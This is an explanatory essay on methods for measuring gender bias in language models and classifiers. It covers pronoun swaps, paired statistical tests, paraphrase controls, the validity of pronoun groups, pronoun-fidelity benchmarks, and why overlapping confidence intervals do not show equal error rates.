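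The direction of the bias also varies between models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) used Winogender on 16 reward models, which score the output of other models during training. Six leaned male, four leaned female and six showed no clear lean. Three of those last six still preferred stereotypical sentences on another gender test.

The closest current equivalent to a sentiment classifier is a decision model, a language model that chooses from a fixed list of options so that software can act on its answer. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) tested six of them on yes-or-no decisions about matters such as loans and visas. Changing the person in the question from a man to a woman changed between 34 and 110 of 3,150 answers, or 1% to 3.5%. Five of the six models gave the favourable answer a slightly higher probability for women, but the average difference never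 exceeded 1.5 percentage points.

Swaps in real medical records produced far more changes. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five models rate the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. They built 9,346 pairs from hospital records by changing the patient's gender and first name. The rating changed in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12% of pairs, and it gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man. For chest pain, the woman received the less urgent rating in 91 pairs and the man in 10.

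### Analysing the pairs

A swap test on labelled texts gives two results for each text, one with *she* and one with *he*, and McNemar's test uses this pairing. Suppose the tester takes the 300 texts with female pronouns and the 700 with male pronouns from the running example, writes the missing version of each, and runs the classifier on all 1,000 pairs.

| Invented data | Right with *he* | Wrong with *he* | Total |
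|---|---|---|---|
| Right with *she* | 676 | 12 | 688 |
| Wrong with *she* | 28 | 284 | 312 |
| Total | 704 | 296 | 1,000 |

The error rate is 31.2% with *she* and 29.6% with *he*, a gap of 1.6 points. The result is the same in both versions for 960 pairs, so the gap comes entirely from the other 40, of which 28 are wrong only with *she* and 12 only with *he*. If the pronoun had no effect on the overall error rate, each of these 40 pairs would be as likely to be wrong with *he* as with *she*. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 12, in either direction, would then be about 0.017. This exact p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

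Now suppose the tester ignores the pairing and treats the results as two separate samples of 1,000 texts. The standard error of the gap is then the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 2.1 points. The gap of 1.6 points is smaller than that, and the p-value is about 0.44, so the same data appear to show no real difference between the pronouns.

Pairing helps because most of the variation comes from the texts. Some are easy and some are hard whatever the pronoun, and this affects both versions equally. If *b* texts are wrong only with *she* and *c* only with *he*, out of *n* pairs, the standard error of the gap is:

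standard error = √( *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n* ) / *n*

With 28, 12 and 1,000, this gives a standard error of 0.63 points. The simple 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.4 to 2.8 points, compared with −2.4 to 5.6 points without pairing. A tester with two unpaired groups would need more than ten times as many texts in each group to get an equally narrow interval.

McNemar's test can still miss a model's sensitivity to pronouns. If a model got 200 texts wrong only with *she* and another 200 wrong only with *he*, the gap would be zero and the test would show no difference, even though the pronoun changed whether the model was right on 40% of the texts. The test also doesn't count changes between two wrong answers. If a classifier labeled a neutral tweet positive with *he* and negative with *she*, the tweet would count as wrong both times. The tester should also report how many labels changed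 and in which direction.

The pairs must also be independent of each other. If all 28 texts that the model gets wrong only with *she* come from one template, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 28. Havinga's 3,150 pairs come from 70 decisions, each repeated with different ages and races, so he bases his test on the averages for the 70 decisions.

### Artificial sentences

Template sentences are short and unlike most of what people write. The 2025 survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* describes the Equity Evaluation Corpus as "a bias stress test rather than a demographic mirror".

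Zhao and colleagues provide evidence for this objection themselves. Besides testing systems on WinoBias, they reversed the genders in OntoNotes, a collection of real text. The neural system's F1 score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9, and an older system's from 61.3 to 60.3. On some WinoBias sentences, the same neural system scored more than 20 points lower when the answer contradicted a stereotype than when it matched one.

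Zhao and colleagues attribute the contrast between the large gap on WinoBias and the small drop on OntoNotes to the other clues in real text, which often make the pronoun's gender irrelevant. WinoBias leaves those clues out on purpose, so its large gap shows that the systems had learned a stereotype and would use it when they had few other clues. How often clues are scarce depends on the application. Short tweets, for example, may offer fewer than news articles. The small drop on OntoNotes also doesn't prove that few answers changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

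### Sensitivity to wording

The choice of words in a template can matter more than gender. *No LLM is Free From Bias* (2025) repeated the Equity Evaluation Corpus test with several small language models. For sentences with the word "displeasing", one model gave an average anger score of 67 for men and 43 for women. For "irritated", it gave 45 for men and 48 for women. A tester who used only "displeasing" would conclude that the model gives men higher anger scores, while one who used only "irritated" would conclude the opposite.

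*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) contrasts questions about one group at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary, with questions that force a choice between two, such as whether it should hire Mary or James. In most of the tests, models looked nearly neutral when asked about one group but showed strong preferences when they had to choose. The difference disappeared when the text contained enough information to determine the right answer. Pronoun swaps present one version at a time, so they may miss preferences that a direct comparison would reveal.

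A more basic problem is that language models sometimes change their answers after any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they reworded a sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer to 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not strong evidence of gender bias.

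Young and Matthews similarly found that Gemini 3 Flash changed 18.5% of its urgency ratings when they replaced a patient's name with another of the same gender and race. It changed only 0.4% when given the same text twice, so it was reacting to the edit and not just answering at random.

Yang and colleagues recommend using a control paraphrase that keeps the meaning and changes about as many words as the pronoun swap does. The amount of rewording has to match because larger edits change more answers. In one of their tests, a model changed 6% of its answers when they altered 5% of the text and 14% when they altered 60%. When they applied this control to an earlier medical study that had reported sensitivity to gender, none of the gender effects remained significant. A paraphrase may accidentally change the meaning, though, which would make the control too strict and could conceal a real effect.

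The direction of the changes can also help distinguish gender bias from general instability. Random changes should favour women about as often as men, while bias should mostly favour one gender. Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in biographies of professors and nurses and had Qwen3-32B choose the profession. The swap changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor", by about 0.5 (enough to turn a probability of 50% into 38%). The model usually gave one profession such a high probability that this shift did not change its answer.

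McNemar's test also relies on direction. Random instability would add about equally to the 28 and the 12, so it would make an effect harder to detect but wouldn't create one.

### Swaps that make a text false or odd

Many real texts read oddly after a pronoun swap. A tweet about a named actress becomes confusing if it calls her "he", and a report of a pregnancy becomes implausible. If the classifier then makes a mistake, it may be because the text is odd. Changing related words such as "actress" and "wife" avoids some contradictions, but then the tester is no longer changing only the pronoun.

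A script that swaps pronouns has to analyse the grammar, because *her* becomes *him* in "I saw her" but *his* in "I saw her car". Zhao and colleagues also replaced people's names with neutral codes so that the names wouldn't clash with the swapped pronouns. This step alone lowered the neural system's score on OntoNotes by 1.3 points, more than the gender reversal did.

Testers can leave out texts in which changing the pronoun doesn't work. After removing obstetric cases, Young and Matthews excluded only 22 of their 9,368 records from the comparison, for complaints such as prostate or ovarian problems. The share excluded would probably be much larger for tweets about celebrities and politicians. The remaining texts might also be the ones in which gender matters least, so testers should report how many they left out and why. People should also relabel the swapped versions, ideally without seeing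 the originals, in case changing the pronoun changes the right answer.

### Test scores and harm

A model can score well on a swap test and still cause harm in use. Rudinger and colleagues write that Winogender may demonstrate gender bias but cannot prove its absence. A model might pass on Winogender's 60 occupations and fail on others, or fail at a different task.

Different tests rank the same models differently. Guey and colleagues ranked nine models by each of eight tests, and the rankings agreed no better than random ones would. Some disagreement was expected because the tests had only 12 to 40 items each and the models were similar. But the rankings still didn't agree for six weaker and more varied models, and Guey and colleagues suggest that the tests measure different things. A company that picked the model with the best WinoBias score would have little reason to expect fewer errors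 in sentiment analysis.

Swapping pronouns also misses any harm that comes from other differences between texts. In *Bias in Bios*, such differences still affected the classifiers after De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted the pronouns.

Comparing group averages can miss an effect that swapping pronouns detects. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the two versions differently in 12% of Young and Matthews's pairs, mostly to the woman's disadvantage. Yet the shares of women and men who received one of the two most urgent ratings differed by only 2.4 percentage points, well within the 5-point difference they had defined in advance as acceptable.

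### Running both tests on one model

The two positions disagree about how much of a gap in real text comes from the pronoun. A tester can measure this by running both tests on the same model and texts. Suppose the 1,000 pairs in the invented results above divide as follows.

| Invented data | Error rate with *she* | Error rate with *he* |
|---|---|---|
| 300 texts that originally had female pronouns | 35.0% (105 errors) | 33.3% (100 errors) |
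| 700 texts that originally had male pronouns | 29.6% (207 errors) | 28.0% (196 errors) |

In the original texts, the error rate is 35% for those with female pronouns and 28% for the others. Within each row, a female pronoun raises the error rate by about 1.6 points. Within each column, the error rate is more than 5 points higher for texts that originally had female pronouns. So the pronoun explains less than a quarter of the 7-point gap, and differences between the texts explain the rest.

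The tester could then compare within labels to see how much of the remaining 5 points comes from the larger share of neutral texts. Paraphrasing each text would show how often any small edit changes the classifier's label. If the 5 points persisted within every label and topic, that would support those who prefer real text, because the classifier would be doing worse on writing about women for reasons a swap can't detect. If the 5 points vanished, a developer would know to improve the classifier's handling of neutral texts. Users would still see more errors on texts about women until then.

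Comparing swap tests with real text would require several models, since any one model could have an unusual result. If models with large gaps in swap tests also had large gaps in real text, developers could rely on swaps, which are easier to repeat. Existing results for *Bias in Bios* come close to such a comparison, but they don't answer the question because they come from different models doing different tasks. Llama 3.1 had an error rate about 7 points higher for men on real biographies, while swaps changed very few of Qwen3-32B's answers. One model chose among many occupations and the other chose between two.

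## Whether pronoun words measure gender

Comparing real texts and swapping pronouns both rest on the assumption that pronouns represent people in some useful way. Supporters of a third position want testers to defend that assumption before computing any intervals. Testers would need to explain what a group of texts containing *she*, *her* or *hers* represents and whom errors on those texts would harm.

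### What "her" can refer to

Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, distinguish several kinds of gender that researchers tend to lump together. Social gender consists of the roles and traits that a society expects of women and men, which lead many people to assume that somebody's cousin who is a librarian is a woman. The other kinds belong to language. Grammatical gender sorts nouns into classes with which other words must agree. Most linguists think English has none, but every German noun has one, and the German word for "girl" is neuter. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs". Referential gender is the gender that a text gives to a particular person, in English mostly through pronouns.

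Pronouns don't match gender one-to-one. Some men who perform in drag, for example, go by *she* on stage and *he* the rest of the time. *MISGENDERED* (Hossain, Dev and Singh, 2023) warns that nobody can infer a person's gender identity from their pronouns. People who use *she* aren't necessarily women, and people who use *xe* may be women or men.

A tweet's author may also differ in gender from anyone it mentions. All of the following invented tweets would go into the female group.

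| Invented tweet | What *her* refers to | What the tweet reveals about gender |
|---|---|---|
| "My sister got her exam results today" | The sister | The person mentioned is probably a woman or girl, and the author could be anyone |
| "As her mother, I am furious with this school" | A daughter | The author is probably a woman, but only the word "mother" reveals this |
| "Her lip sync won the whole season" | A drag performer | The performer goes by *she* on stage and may be a man |
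| "Took her out past the lighthouse before the storm" | A boat | Nothing about any person |
| "Every nurse should know her rights" | No particular person | The author may associate nursing with women |

### Whom an error harms

Whose gender matters depends on how people use the classifier. Wrong labels misrepresent the people mentioned when a newspaper counts hostile tweets about politicians, but they silence authors when a website uses the same classifier to hide hostile posts. Grouping tweets by pronoun helps the newspaper somewhat but helps the website very little, because people rarely tweet about themselves in the third person. The website's owners would learn more by grouping posts by the author's gender, as Smirnov and colleagues did.

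Cao and Daumé describe similar differences for coreference systems. A search engine that ranks pages by how often they mention a person might overlook pages about someone who uses *xe*. A program that reads résumés might miss the jobs a man held before he transitioned and changed his pronouns. Because he now uses *he*, a tester who looked for harm to transgender people only in texts with *they* or neopronouns would not find his case.

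### Constructs and measures

Psychologists have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as intelligence. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) borrows two of their terms. A construct is what a researcher wants to know about, and an operationalization is the observable stand-in that the researcher measures. An IQ test is an operationalization of intelligence. In the iSEA example, the construct is gender bias, and the operationalization is a difference in error rates between texts that match different word lists.

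Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, which here is gender. It is separate from reliability, which is a measurement's freedom from random error. A confidence interval reflects only random error. The interval for the female group would be equally narrow if every *her* referred to a boat instead of a woman, so a narrow interval is not evidence that the pronouns measure gender.

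Even a valid measure can be hard to interpret. Van der Wal and colleagues imagine a teacher who asks children to calculate 8!, 9! and 10! (8! is 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1). A child who gets two right isn't twice as good at arithmetic as one who gets one right, and the test can't distinguish average pupils from weak ones, because they will all score zero. Similarly, a 14-point gap in error rates needn't mean twice as much gender bias as a 7-point gap.

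Researchers often skip these questions. Blodgett and colleagues complained in 2020 that papers on language technology rarely defined "bias", and that their methods therefore fitted their motives poorly. In *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (2024), Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues reviewed 146 papers that proposed measures of bias. For 25% of the papers, they couldn't tell which kind of bias the researchers meant to measure, although about a third of these papers cited Blodgett and colleagues' complaint. Another common fault, found in 24% of all the papers, was to treat the construct and its operationalization as the same thing. One paper was ostensibly about biases such as racism, ageism and sexism, but its tests measured whether a model associated pleasant words more with flowers than with insects, and more with musical instruments than with weapons. Of the 146 papers, 47% mentioned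 no intended use and only 28 discussed reliability.

Cao and Daumé examined about 150 papers that mentioned gender. Among those that dealt with both linguistic and social gender, 27 could be classified by whether they distinguished the two, and only three did. Most of the papers on social gender assumed that there were only two genders, and Cao and Daumé acknowledge that two of Daumé's earlier papers did too.

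In 2021, Dev and colleagues made the related objection that a measure with only two genders supports only limited conclusions, and that using it may itself do harm by adding to the lack of recognition of other genders. Van der Wal and colleagues endorse this objection. Testers sometimes use such measures for practical reasons. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares the genders that models assign to people in 15 occupations with US employment statistics. Those statistics count only women and men, so the comparison does too, which the paper lists as a limitation.

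### The "non-binary or plural" group

Yuan and colleagues avoided a two-gender test by adding a third group for what they called "a non-binary or plural pronoun". That label is accurate, but the texts in the group have little in common. In the running example, a person who read all 600 texts with *they* or *them* might find that only 30 use the word for one person.

| Use of *they* or *them* (invented data) | Texts | Errors | Error rate |
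|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Plural | 570 | 159 | 28% |
| Both together | 600 | 174 | 29% |

The classifier gets 50% of the singular texts wrong, compared with 28% of the plural ones. The combined rate of 29% barely reflects this difference because 95% of the texts are plural. If the classifier had labelled all 30 singular texts correctly, the combined rate would be 26.5%, and if it had got all 30 wrong, the rate would be 31.5%. Both figures lie inside the group's 95% confidence interval of 25.4% to 32.6%, so the combined rate could look ordinary however badly the classifier handled singular *they*. The 50% rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 30 texts, but those are the relevant texts for measuring errors on singular *they*.

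Even the 30 singular texts aren't all about non-binary people. "Someone left their umbrella on the bus" uses singular *they* because the owner is unknown. In "Alex said they're running late", Alex may have chosen that pronoun, or the writer may not know Alex's gender. Some non-binary people also use pronouns other than *they*. *Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) cites the Gender Census, a survey in which just over 75% of respondents chose *they*. To learn how the classifier treats writing about non-binary people, a tester would need texts about people who have publicly described themselves as non-binary, whatever their pronouns.

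### Separating singular from plural *they*

People can separate the two uses of *they* by reading each text and marking the pronoun as singular, plural or unclear. Ideally, two people do this independently, without seeing the classifier's labels. They should also record whether a singular *they* refers to a specific person or to someone unknown.

Cao and Daumé collected 95 documents, including Wikipedia articles about non-binary people, articles from LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction, and each marked which words referred to the same person. Their annotations agreed with an F1 of 92%. Most of the differences were mentions that one of them had overlooked, and few were real disagreements. But Cao and Daumé are experts, and their documents were long. A tweet like "they were amazing last night" could be about a singer or a band, and an annotator can't tell which without more context.

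Less expert annotators may find *they* especially difficult. In another experiment, Cao and Daumé asked crowd workers which of two names a pronoun in a Wikipedia passage referred to. Accuracy dropped significantly when gender-neutral pronouns replaced *he* and *she*, so the workers had evidently been using gender as a clue.

Coreference resolution is the automatic alternative. If a program links *they* to "Alex", the use is probably singular, and if it links *they* to "the players", it is plural. The best of the five systems that Cao and Daumé tried on their 95 documents reached an F1 of only 34%. The systems detected at least 95% of the pronouns *he* and *she*, about 90% of *they* and only about 13% of neopronouns. Two of them found no neopronouns at all. Current language models should do much better, but even an accurate sorter can distort the comparison when one group is so much larger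 than the other.

If a program correctly sorts 90% of the singular texts and 90% of the plural texts, it finds 27 of the 30 singular texts but also marks 57 of the 570 plural texts as singular. The group it marks as singular has 84 texts, most of them plural. If the program's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier will mislabel about 29 of those 84 texts, or 35%. Its error rate on the other 516 texts will be 28%, so the gap shrinks from 22 points to 7.

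A person can fix most of this problem by reading only the 84 texts the program picked out and removing the plural ones. The remaining 27 will have an error rate close to 50%, unless the three texts the program missed were unusual. They may well be, because the sentiment classifier may also misclassify texts that the sorting program mislabels. The tester should therefore also read a random sample of the texts the program marked as plural.

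### Parsers that missed "hers" and "theirs"

Software can also fail at the simpler task of recognising a pronoun. A parser is a program that labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, pronoun and so on, and works out how the words fit together. Monarch and Morrison (2020), in *Detecting Independent Pronoun Bias with Partially-Synthetic Data Generation*, found that more than a dozen systems, including parsers from Amazon and Google, recognised "his" as a pronoun but labelled "hers" and "theirs" as nouns or adjectives. Parsers from 20 years earlier had made the same mistakes.

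The cause was largely English grammar. "His" has the same form in "his car" and "the car is his", so a parser trained on many examples of the first use also recognises the second. "Hers" and "theirs" differ from "her" and "their", so a parser has to learn them from much rarer examples. Monarch and Morrison conclude that a difference between words that isn't itself a bias can become one in a model. They published a set of example sentences to fix the problem. Some systems still failed to recognise "themself" after their developers had corrected "hers" and "theirs".

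Monarch and Morrison found a similar pattern in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They had it complete thousands of sentences such as "the camera is ...", using 104 possessions. For 103 of them, BERT gave "his" a higher probability than "hers" or "theirs". For 92, the imbalance toward "his" over "hers" was clearly stronger than in BERT's training text.

Someone testing a sentiment classifier might use a parser to find pronouns or prepare pronoun swaps. One of these faulty parsers would drop a text from the female group if its only female pronoun was "hers", but would keep the matching text with "his" in the male group. This would probably affect few texts, but all of them would be missing from the female group. A plain word list avoids this error.

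### Tests of pronoun fidelity

Pronoun fidelity is a model's ability to keep using the pronouns a text has given for a person. Hossain and colleagues tested it with short passages that name a person, state their pronouns and then leave a gap for a pronoun. A passage might state that Aamari's pronouns are *xe*, *xem* and *xyr*, and continue with a sentence about "[gap] book signing event". The model has to choose among the possessive forms of 11 pronoun sets, and the right answer is *xyr*.

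The models, which all date from 2023 or earlier, chose correctly 75.9% of the time for *he* and *she*, 34.2% for *they* and 7.7% for neopronouns. Random guessing among 11 options would be right about 9% of the time. One likely reason for the gap is that masculine pronouns were far more common in training. In the text used for one of the model families, they appeared 220 times as often as the forms of *xe*. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy on neopronouns to 64.7% at best.

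Tang and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 with newer models, which have since been superseded as well. Without worked examples, the models chose the right form this often:

| Model | *he* | *she* | *they* | *xe* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 95.2% | 98.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 90.2% | 94.1% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.3% | 86.4% | 94.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen-Turbo | 88.8% | 88.8% | 64.4% | 55.7% |
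| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.0% | 15.7% | 24.0% | 46.5% |

The two best models no longer had any special difficulty with *they* or *xe*. DeepSeek-V3's results are odd because a capable model should be able to handle *he*. With a few worked examples, its accuracy rose to 77.9% for *he* and 99.7% for *they*, so its earlier errors probably came from trouble with the task rather than with the pronouns. Van der Wal and colleagues warn about this validity problem, in which a test of bias partly measures general ability.

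Tang and colleagues also added a task in which the model reads a sentence such as "Xe cried loudly and often" and chooses whether the person is most likely male, female or non-binary. They counted "non-binary" as the only right answer for *xe* and "male" as the only right answer for *he*. When a person with a female name was called *he*, Claude 4 Sonnet answered "male" 41.7% of the time. "Male" is a reasonable guess, but marking every other answer wrong assumes that the pronoun determines the person's gender. Hossain and colleagues, whose test Tang and colleagues extended, explicitly reject that assumption.

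The passages in these tests mention only one person. Gautam and colleagues built a larger test, RUFF, to measure how mentioning a second person affects accuracy. In one example, an accountant has eaten a big meal, so "her stomach was full", and the model must fill in the pronoun in a sentence about the accountant's charges. Across 37 versions of older models, accuracy was highest for *he*, then *she*, and lowest for *they* and *xe*. Adding one sentence about a second person, such as a taxpayer, with a different pronoun lowered accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. Two people who tried a sample of the passages got 99.8% right.

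RUFF also gives a reason not to group *they* with neopronouns. The left-to-right text generation models with at least 6.7 billion parameters did better on *xe* than on singular *they*, although *xe* is far rarer. Gautam and colleagues suggest that this could reflect people's own difficulty with *they* for a specific, known person.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026) investigated the causes of these mistakes in ten models. Suppose a text calls a technician *they* and then mentions a customer who uses *she*. A model that has linked the technician to the right pronoun will continue with *they*. One that repeats the latest pronoun will write *she*, and one that follows the stereotype of technicians will write *he*. Trinley and colleagues copied parts of a model's internal state from one passage to another to see how its answers changed.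 They found all three tendencies, which together accounted for 91% to 99.5% of the models' choices. So some wrong pronouns come from stereotypes and others from repetition. Their results don't cover neopronouns.

*GRUFF* (2026) adapts RUFF to German, where nouns and articles can also indicate gender (a male vet is "der Tierarzt" and a female vet "die Tierärztin"). *ProText* (2026) tests whether models misgender people when summarising or rewriting longer English texts, including some with *they* and some with no pronouns.

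### Wrong pronouns and wrong labels

A fidelity error misgenders somebody, while a sentiment classifier's error only mislabels a text, since the classifier writes no pronouns. Either mistake can occur without the other. A classifier could label "Sam finally got xyr visa, what a day!" as positive because of "finally" and the exclamation mark, without interpreting *xyr* at all. A model that always uses Sam's pronouns correctly could still misread a sarcastic tweet about Sam.

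In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)*, Shan, Diana and Zhou (2025) tested both kinds of ability. Their index is the average of seven measures, which they applied to 22 models and 11 sets of pronouns. For one measure, they gave each model the beginning of a text and checked whether it continued with the same pronoun. Averaged over all the pronouns, Claude 4 did so 75% of the time, GPT-4o 73%, GPT-4 65% and GPT-2 22%. For another, they changed the pronouns in 100 mathematics problems. GPT-4o solved about 80% of the problems, and its accuracy hardly varied with the pronoun. A model can therefore have trouble writing a pronoun without being less accurate on texts that contain it.

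The pronoun scores need careful interpretation. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored poorly partly because almost half its continuations contained no pronouns. Avoiding pronouns may be clumsy, but it doesn't misgender anyone. When a prompt specified no gender, none of the 22 models ever produced a neopronoun.

For another measure, Shan and colleagues changed the pronoun at the start of a prompt and compared the sentiment of what the model wrote next. They scored the sentiment with a close relative of the Twitter classifier in Bob's scenario. If this classifier is itself sensitive to pronouns, the result will partly reflect the classifier's faults instead of the tested model's. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may be biased.

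### What an imperfect proxy can show

Supporters of pronoun-group tests can reply that a proxy doesn't have to be perfect to reveal a fault, much as Yuan and colleagues do in defence of their automatic rules. If a classifier mislabels 35% of texts with female pronouns and 28% of texts with male ones, those errors are real, whatever the pronouns stand for.

Amazon's automated system for screening job applicants ranked women lower and penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as Delobelle and colleagues recount. Like *her*, the word doesn't measure gender, since most women's résumés don't contain it and a man who coached a women's football team might use it. But the word helped Amazon find the fault and see who was likely to be harmed. The company first edited the system to treat such terms neutrally, then abandoned the project in 2018.

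This reply doesn't justify reporting the 7-point gap as a measurement of bias against women, because some texts with female pronouns aren't about women, and the true gap could be larger or smaller. Suppose that in 50 of the 300 texts with female pronouns, the pronoun refers to a boat, a pet or a male drag performer. If the classifier errs on 14 of these 50 texts (28%), the other 250 contain 91 errors. The error rate for texts about women is then 36.4%, and the gap grows to 8.4 points. If it errs on 35 of the 50 instead, the other 250 contain 70 errors, and the gap disappears because the error rate for texts about women is 28%, the same as for the male group.

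In the first case, the poor proxy can only weaken a real effect, so any gap it finds is a cautious estimate. This is often assumed of poor proxies in general, but it isn't true in the second case. The difference depends on whether the misplaced texts are unusually hard, which the tester can find out only by reading them.

### Evidence that would validate a pronoun group

When reading a random sample from each group, the tester should record whom each pronoun refers to and whether the text is really about that person. For public figures, the tester can also compare the pronoun with how the person describes themselves. The tester should also look for texts that the group leaves out, such as "Serena wins again!", which is about a woman but contains no pronoun. If the classifier makes fewer mistakes on such texts, its error rate on the female group will be higher than its error rate on writing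 about women in general.

The tester can then check whether the pronoun gap agrees with other evidence, which psychologists call convergent validity. For several classifiers, one could measure both the pronoun gap and the gap on texts about people who have stated their gender. If the classifiers with the largest pronoun gaps also have the largest gaps on the second set, the pronoun groups are a reasonable substitute for stated gender. Van der Wal and colleagues consider it even better to compare a measure with harm in actual use, such as the error in the newspaper's count of negative tweets about women politicians. They also cite several studies in which measures of supposedly the same bias didn't correlate, so such agreement isn't guaranteed.

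A valid measure should also have divergent validity, meaning that it is unrelated to things it isn't supposed to measure. If the pronoun gap depends mainly on the share of neutral tweets in each group, or on how often pronouns appear as objects instead of subjects, it measures those things and not gender. A small gap could also mean that the classifier is so poor that its predictions are random for every text.

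Finally, van der Wal and colleagues suggest trying a bias measure on a model deliberately made more biased. A tester could have human readers, rather than a pronoun search, pick out texts about women, then train a sentiment classifier on data in which many of those texts have the wrong label. If this classifier's pronoun gap is no larger than an ordinary classifier's, the pronoun groups are too loosely connected to women to detect even a deliberate fault.

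## Whether overlapping intervals mean equal error rates

A tester has to judge whether chance alone could have produced the measured gap in error rates between pronoun groups. In the iSEA example, Yuan and colleagues infer that the error rates don't differ significantly because the 95% confidence intervals overlap.

Two intervals can overlap even when there is evidence that the true error rates differ. In the running example, the female group's interval runs from 29.6% to 40.4% and the male group's from 24.7% to 31.3%, so a rate of 30.5% lies inside both. But if both true rates were 30.5%, the female sample's rate would be 4.5 points too high and the male sample's 2.5 points too low. Sampling errors at least that large occur in about 10% and 14% of samples respectively, so neither is remarkable by itself. It is much rarer for both to occur at once and in opposite directions, and checking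 for overlap ignores this.

### Two different thresholds

The female interval starts 1.96 standard errors below the female error rate, and the male interval ends 1.96 standard errors above the male one. The intervals therefore separate only if

gap > 1.96 × (SE₁ + SE₂)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates. In the running example these are 2.75 and 1.70 points. Their sum is 4.45, so the gap would have to exceed 8.7 points.

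A test of the difference uses the standard error of the gap itself. If the two samples are independent, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two variances, and the standard error is its square root. The difference is significant at the 0.05 level if

gap > 1.96 × √( SE₁² + SE₂² )

The standard error of the gap is 3.23 points, so the gap only has to exceed 6.3 points to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Miller uses the same formula to compare the scores of two language models.

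The measured gap of 7 points falls between the two thresholds. Its 95% confidence interval is about 0.7 to 13.3 points, which excludes zero, and the p-value is about 0.03. The difference is therefore statistically significant even though the two groups' intervals overlap.

The square root of the sum of the squared standard errors is always smaller than the sum of the standard errors, just as the long side of a right triangle is shorter than the other two sides combined. The two methods differ most when the standard errors are equal. The gap between the error rates must then be 41% larger to separate the intervals than to be statistically significant in the test.

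| Pair (invented data) | Gap | Do the 95% intervals overlap? | 95% interval for the gap | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female and male | 7 points | Yes | 0.7 to 13.3 points | 0.03 |
| Female and *they* or *them* | 6 points | Yes | −0.5 to 12.5 points | 0.07 |
| *They* or *them* and male | 1 point | Yes | −3.9 to 5.9 points | 0.69 |

All three pairs of intervals overlap, although the p-values for the differences range from 0.03 to 0.69. Yuan and colleagues may be right that their difference was not significant, but the overlap doesn't establish that.

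### How much the overlap check misses

*On judging the significance of differences by examining the overlap* (Schenker and Gentleman, 2001) compares the overlap check with the standard test. Whenever the overlap check finds a difference, so does the standard test, but the reverse isn't true. The overlap check therefore produces fewer false alarms but misses more real differences.

For groups like the female and male ones in the running example, waiting for the intervals to separate amounts to using a significance threshold of about 0.007 instead of 0.05. If the true gap were exactly 7 points, the standard test would detect it in about 58% of repeated samples and the overlap check in about 30%, so a biased classifier is more likely to pass the overlap check.

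Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, reanalysed an experiment in which Americans chose which of two high school seniors should receive a scholarship. One student led a Young Democrats group and the other a Young Republicans group. The published charts allowed 30 comparisons between respondents of different political leanings. Judging these comparisons by whether the 95% intervals overlapped gave the wrong answer for seven of them.

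Categories can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, and widening the intervals doesn't fix this. *The Landscape of College-level Data Visualization Courses* (2024) gives an example in which three categories make up 25%, 35% and 40% of a sample. With 120 observations, all the 95% intervals overlap, yet at least one pair differs significantly. With 200 observations, the intervals all overlap when widened to 98.3% to allow for three comparisons, but an equally strict test still finds a significant difference.

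Fisher (2026), in *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, warns that many researchers still mistakenly read overlapping intervals as showing that two populations don't differ.

Schenker and Gentleman would allow the overlap check in formal testing only if analysts know its faults and lack the information for a better method. iSEA has the number of texts and errors in every group, which is enough for a better method. It could also bootstrap the difference in error rates by resampling both groups repeatedly, subtracting one error rate from the other each time, and reporting the middle 95% of the differences.

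A reader who has only a chart can often still calculate the interval for the gap by first recovering each group's standard error. A simple 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide, so dividing its width by 3.92 gives the standard error. The female group's interval is 10.8 points wide, so its standard error is about 2.75 points.

### When a glance is enough

The overlap check is reliable in one direction. If two 95% intervals don't overlap, the difference between the rates is significant at the 0.05 level, provided the assumptions behind the intervals hold. This is true even if the rates are correlated, because the standard error of their difference can't exceed the sum of their standard errors.

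Greenland and colleagues add a rule for the opposite case. If one group's interval contains the other group's measured rate, the difference is not significant. The interval for *they* or *them* (25.4% to 32.6%) contains the male rate of 28%, so that pair needs no further calculation. Neither rule covers the female group's comparisons, so the tester has to calculate whether those differences are significant.

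*Inference by eye* (Cumming, 2008) gives a rougher guide for this middle ground. An interval's arm is the distance from the measured rate to the end of the interval. If two intervals just touch, the p-value is about 0.01, and they can overlap by about half an arm before it reaches 0.05. The female and male arms average 4.4 points, and the intervals overlap by 1.7 points, which is less than half an arm and suggests a p-value below 0.05. The arms for female and for *they* or *them* average 4.5 points, and the intervals overlap by 3 points, which is more than half an arm and suggests a p-value above 0.05. Both results agree with the p-values in the table.

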